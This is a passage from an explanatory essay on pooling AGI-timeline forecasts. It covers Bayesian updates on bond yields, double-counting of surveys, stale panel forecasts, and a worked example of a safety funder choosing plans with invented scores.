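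Low rates should also reduce the reader's trust in bonds. In the illustration, that trust falls from 50% to 46%, because low rates are slightly less likely if bonds are informative than if they aren't. It falls much further for someone who began with a 90% belief in short timelines. For that person, the probability of low rates is only 0.17 if bonds are informative and 0.6 if they aren't, so trust in bonds falls to 22%, while belief in short timelines falls only to 82%. Chow and colleagues present low rates as evidence either of longer timelines or of a market mistake, and two reasonable people could choose differently between these explanations because they started with different beliefs about timelines. Chow and colleagues also describe their argument as "only one model among a mixture", which is roughly equivalent to setting trust in bonds well below 100%.

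Bond yields from another country would add less evidence than they seem to. If the reader learned that UK rates were low too, multiplying the two Bayes factors would give 4. But if US investors haven't thought about AI, UK investors probably haven't either. If the two markets are either both trustworthy or both not, and their rates are otherwise independent, the combined factor is (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.6²) = 0.50 / 0.185, or 2.7. The chance of short timelines would then be 20%, instead of 14% with a factor of 4. Even 2.7 is too high, because rates in different countries move together for many other reasons.

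For the same reason, a low yield in December adds little new evidence for someone who has already updated on November's. The starting 40% also has to come from evidence other than interest rates. If a reader took it from forecasters who had already lowered their estimates because of the bond argument, the reader would be counting that argument twice.

The illustration doesn't settle how to read current yields, because its four probabilities are invented and 3.19% is not especially low. Also, if AGI would leave most people's consumption growing at about 2% a year, low rates are about as likely whether AGI arrives early or late, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 even if investors are very well informed.

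### Surveys that forecasters have already read

Averaging a survey with a forecast that already draws on it counts the survey twice. Suppose forecasters gave a survey of AI researchers 30% of the weight in their forecast. If a reader then weights the survey and the forecast equally, the survey's total share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%. A reader who wants that share to be 40% would give the survey a direct weight of (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 14%. A reader who wants it to be 30% or less would leave the survey out and use the forecast alone.

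The error is worse when the reader multiplies odds instead of averaging. In another invented case, everyone starts with a 20% chance of AGI by some year, or odds of 1:4. The survey justifies doubling the odds, and the forecasters' own research justifies tripling them. Forecasters who have taken the survey into account will have odds of 6:4, or 60%. If the reader doubles those odds again for the survey, the result is 75%. The remedy is to use the forecasters' 60% unchanged. If they hadn't read the survey, they would have said 43%, and the reader would be right to double the odds, which gives 60%.

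Readers rarely know how much weight forecasters gave a survey, but dates can show which surveys were available to them. AI Impacts published the report on its fourth survey in September 2026, so neither the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in the spring nor Metaculus users in July could have relied on it. Both could have used the 2023 survey. A Metaculus forecast from December 2026 might draw on both surveys and the panel's forecasts.

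That still doesn't make the fourth survey independent evidence. Its respondents had watched the same chatbots improve as everyone else, and any of them could have looked up the Metaculus forecast before answering. Forecasters' written explanations can also reveal shared information. If most mention the survey, or a particular chart of AI progress, a reader can treat the forecasters and that source as one group and give the group a single share of the weight.

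### When only one source moves

Metaculus forecasts change daily, while years can pass between surveys of AI researchers, so the sources often disagree just because one is newer. How far the pooled forecast should move depends on why the newer source changed.

Suppose a crowd's probability of AGI by 2039 rises from 50% to 60% in a month, while an expert panel's latest forecast is still 20%. An equally weighted linear pool of the two rises from 35% to 40%. This rise is appropriate if the panel forecast again that month and stayed at 20%, since its members could have reacted to the news and decided not to.

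If nobody has asked the panel again, its 20% is out of date. The crowd's odds rose from 1 to 1.5, and if the cause was a new AI model that everyone can see, panellists would probably react similarly. Multiplying their odds by 1.5 gives 27% and raises the pool to about 44%. A cautious reader could assume that panellists would react half as strongly in log odds, which gives 23% for the panel and about 42% for the pool.

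The pooled forecast should hardly move if the crowd's forecast changed because different people submitted predictions. On Metaculus, a reader could check this by seeing whether the people who had already forecast also changed their answers. If Zvi is right that many of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were only catching up with old news, a reader who had accounted for that news when it came out should have changed their own forecast very little.

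The weight of a change in bond yields as evidence also depends on its cause. Investors mostly attributed the 2026 rise to borrowing and monetary policy. If they were right, the rise was about equally likely whether or not anyone expected AGI soon, so its Bayes factor is close to 1.

### Decisions that depend on early or late arrival

Pooling forecasts into one date can lead to a worse decision than relying on any one of them. Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety research thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving around 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving around 2060. The average date is 2045. The table gives each of four possible plans an invented score out of 100.

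| Plan | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2060 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on quick projects | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Train new researchers over 15 years | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Split the money | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Time a programme to finish in 2044 | 10 | 60 | 35 |

The programme that finishes in 2044 fits the average date but is the worst choice, because it is too late for one scenario and partly out of date in the other. Splitting the money between quick projects and training is best. It does better than the average of the two because the foundation can fund the most promising projects of each kind first.

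The foundation should therefore keep the two scenarios separate and pool only their probabilities. With these scores, training is best if the chance of early arrival is below 29%, and quick projects are best if it is above 60%. The foundation should split the money if the chance is between those values. It only needs some confidence about which of the three ranges contains the probability.

The foundation can change the weights to see how secure the choice is. Suppose that, after it has converted all the answers to forecasts of the same event, a panel gives early arrival a 10% chance, a survey 30% and a crowd 65%.

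| Weights | Chance of early arrival | Best plan | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35% | Split | 4.8 points |
| Panel doubled | 29% | Train | 0.6 points |
| Survey doubled | 34% | Split | 3.7 points |
| Crowd doubled | 43% | Split | 11.1 points |
| Panel and survey treated as one source | 43% | Split | 11.1 points |
| Crowd left out | 20% | Train | 8.0 points |

Spending everything on quick projects is never best unless the crowd has about 89% of the weight, with the rest shared equally between the other two. The choice between splitting the money and training researchers depends on the weights. Doubling the panel's weight hardly matters, because the two plans are then almost equally good, but leaving out the crowd makes a real difference. The foundation should therefore spend its time deciding whether the crowd deserves any weight, rather than making fine adjustments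 to all three. It should also check the scores, which are at least as uncertain as the probabilities. If splitting the money scored only 60 under early arrival, training would be best up to a 33% chance of early arrival instead of 29%.

Interest rates could also change the decision. If the three sources don't already reflect them, applying the Bayes factor of 2 from the earlier illustration would lower the chance of early arrival from 35% to 21%, and training researchers would become the best plan. A foundation that gave bonds only a 10% chance of being informative would still put early arrival at 32% and split the money. With these numbers, it would switch to training researchers once it gave bonds about a 21% chance of being informative.
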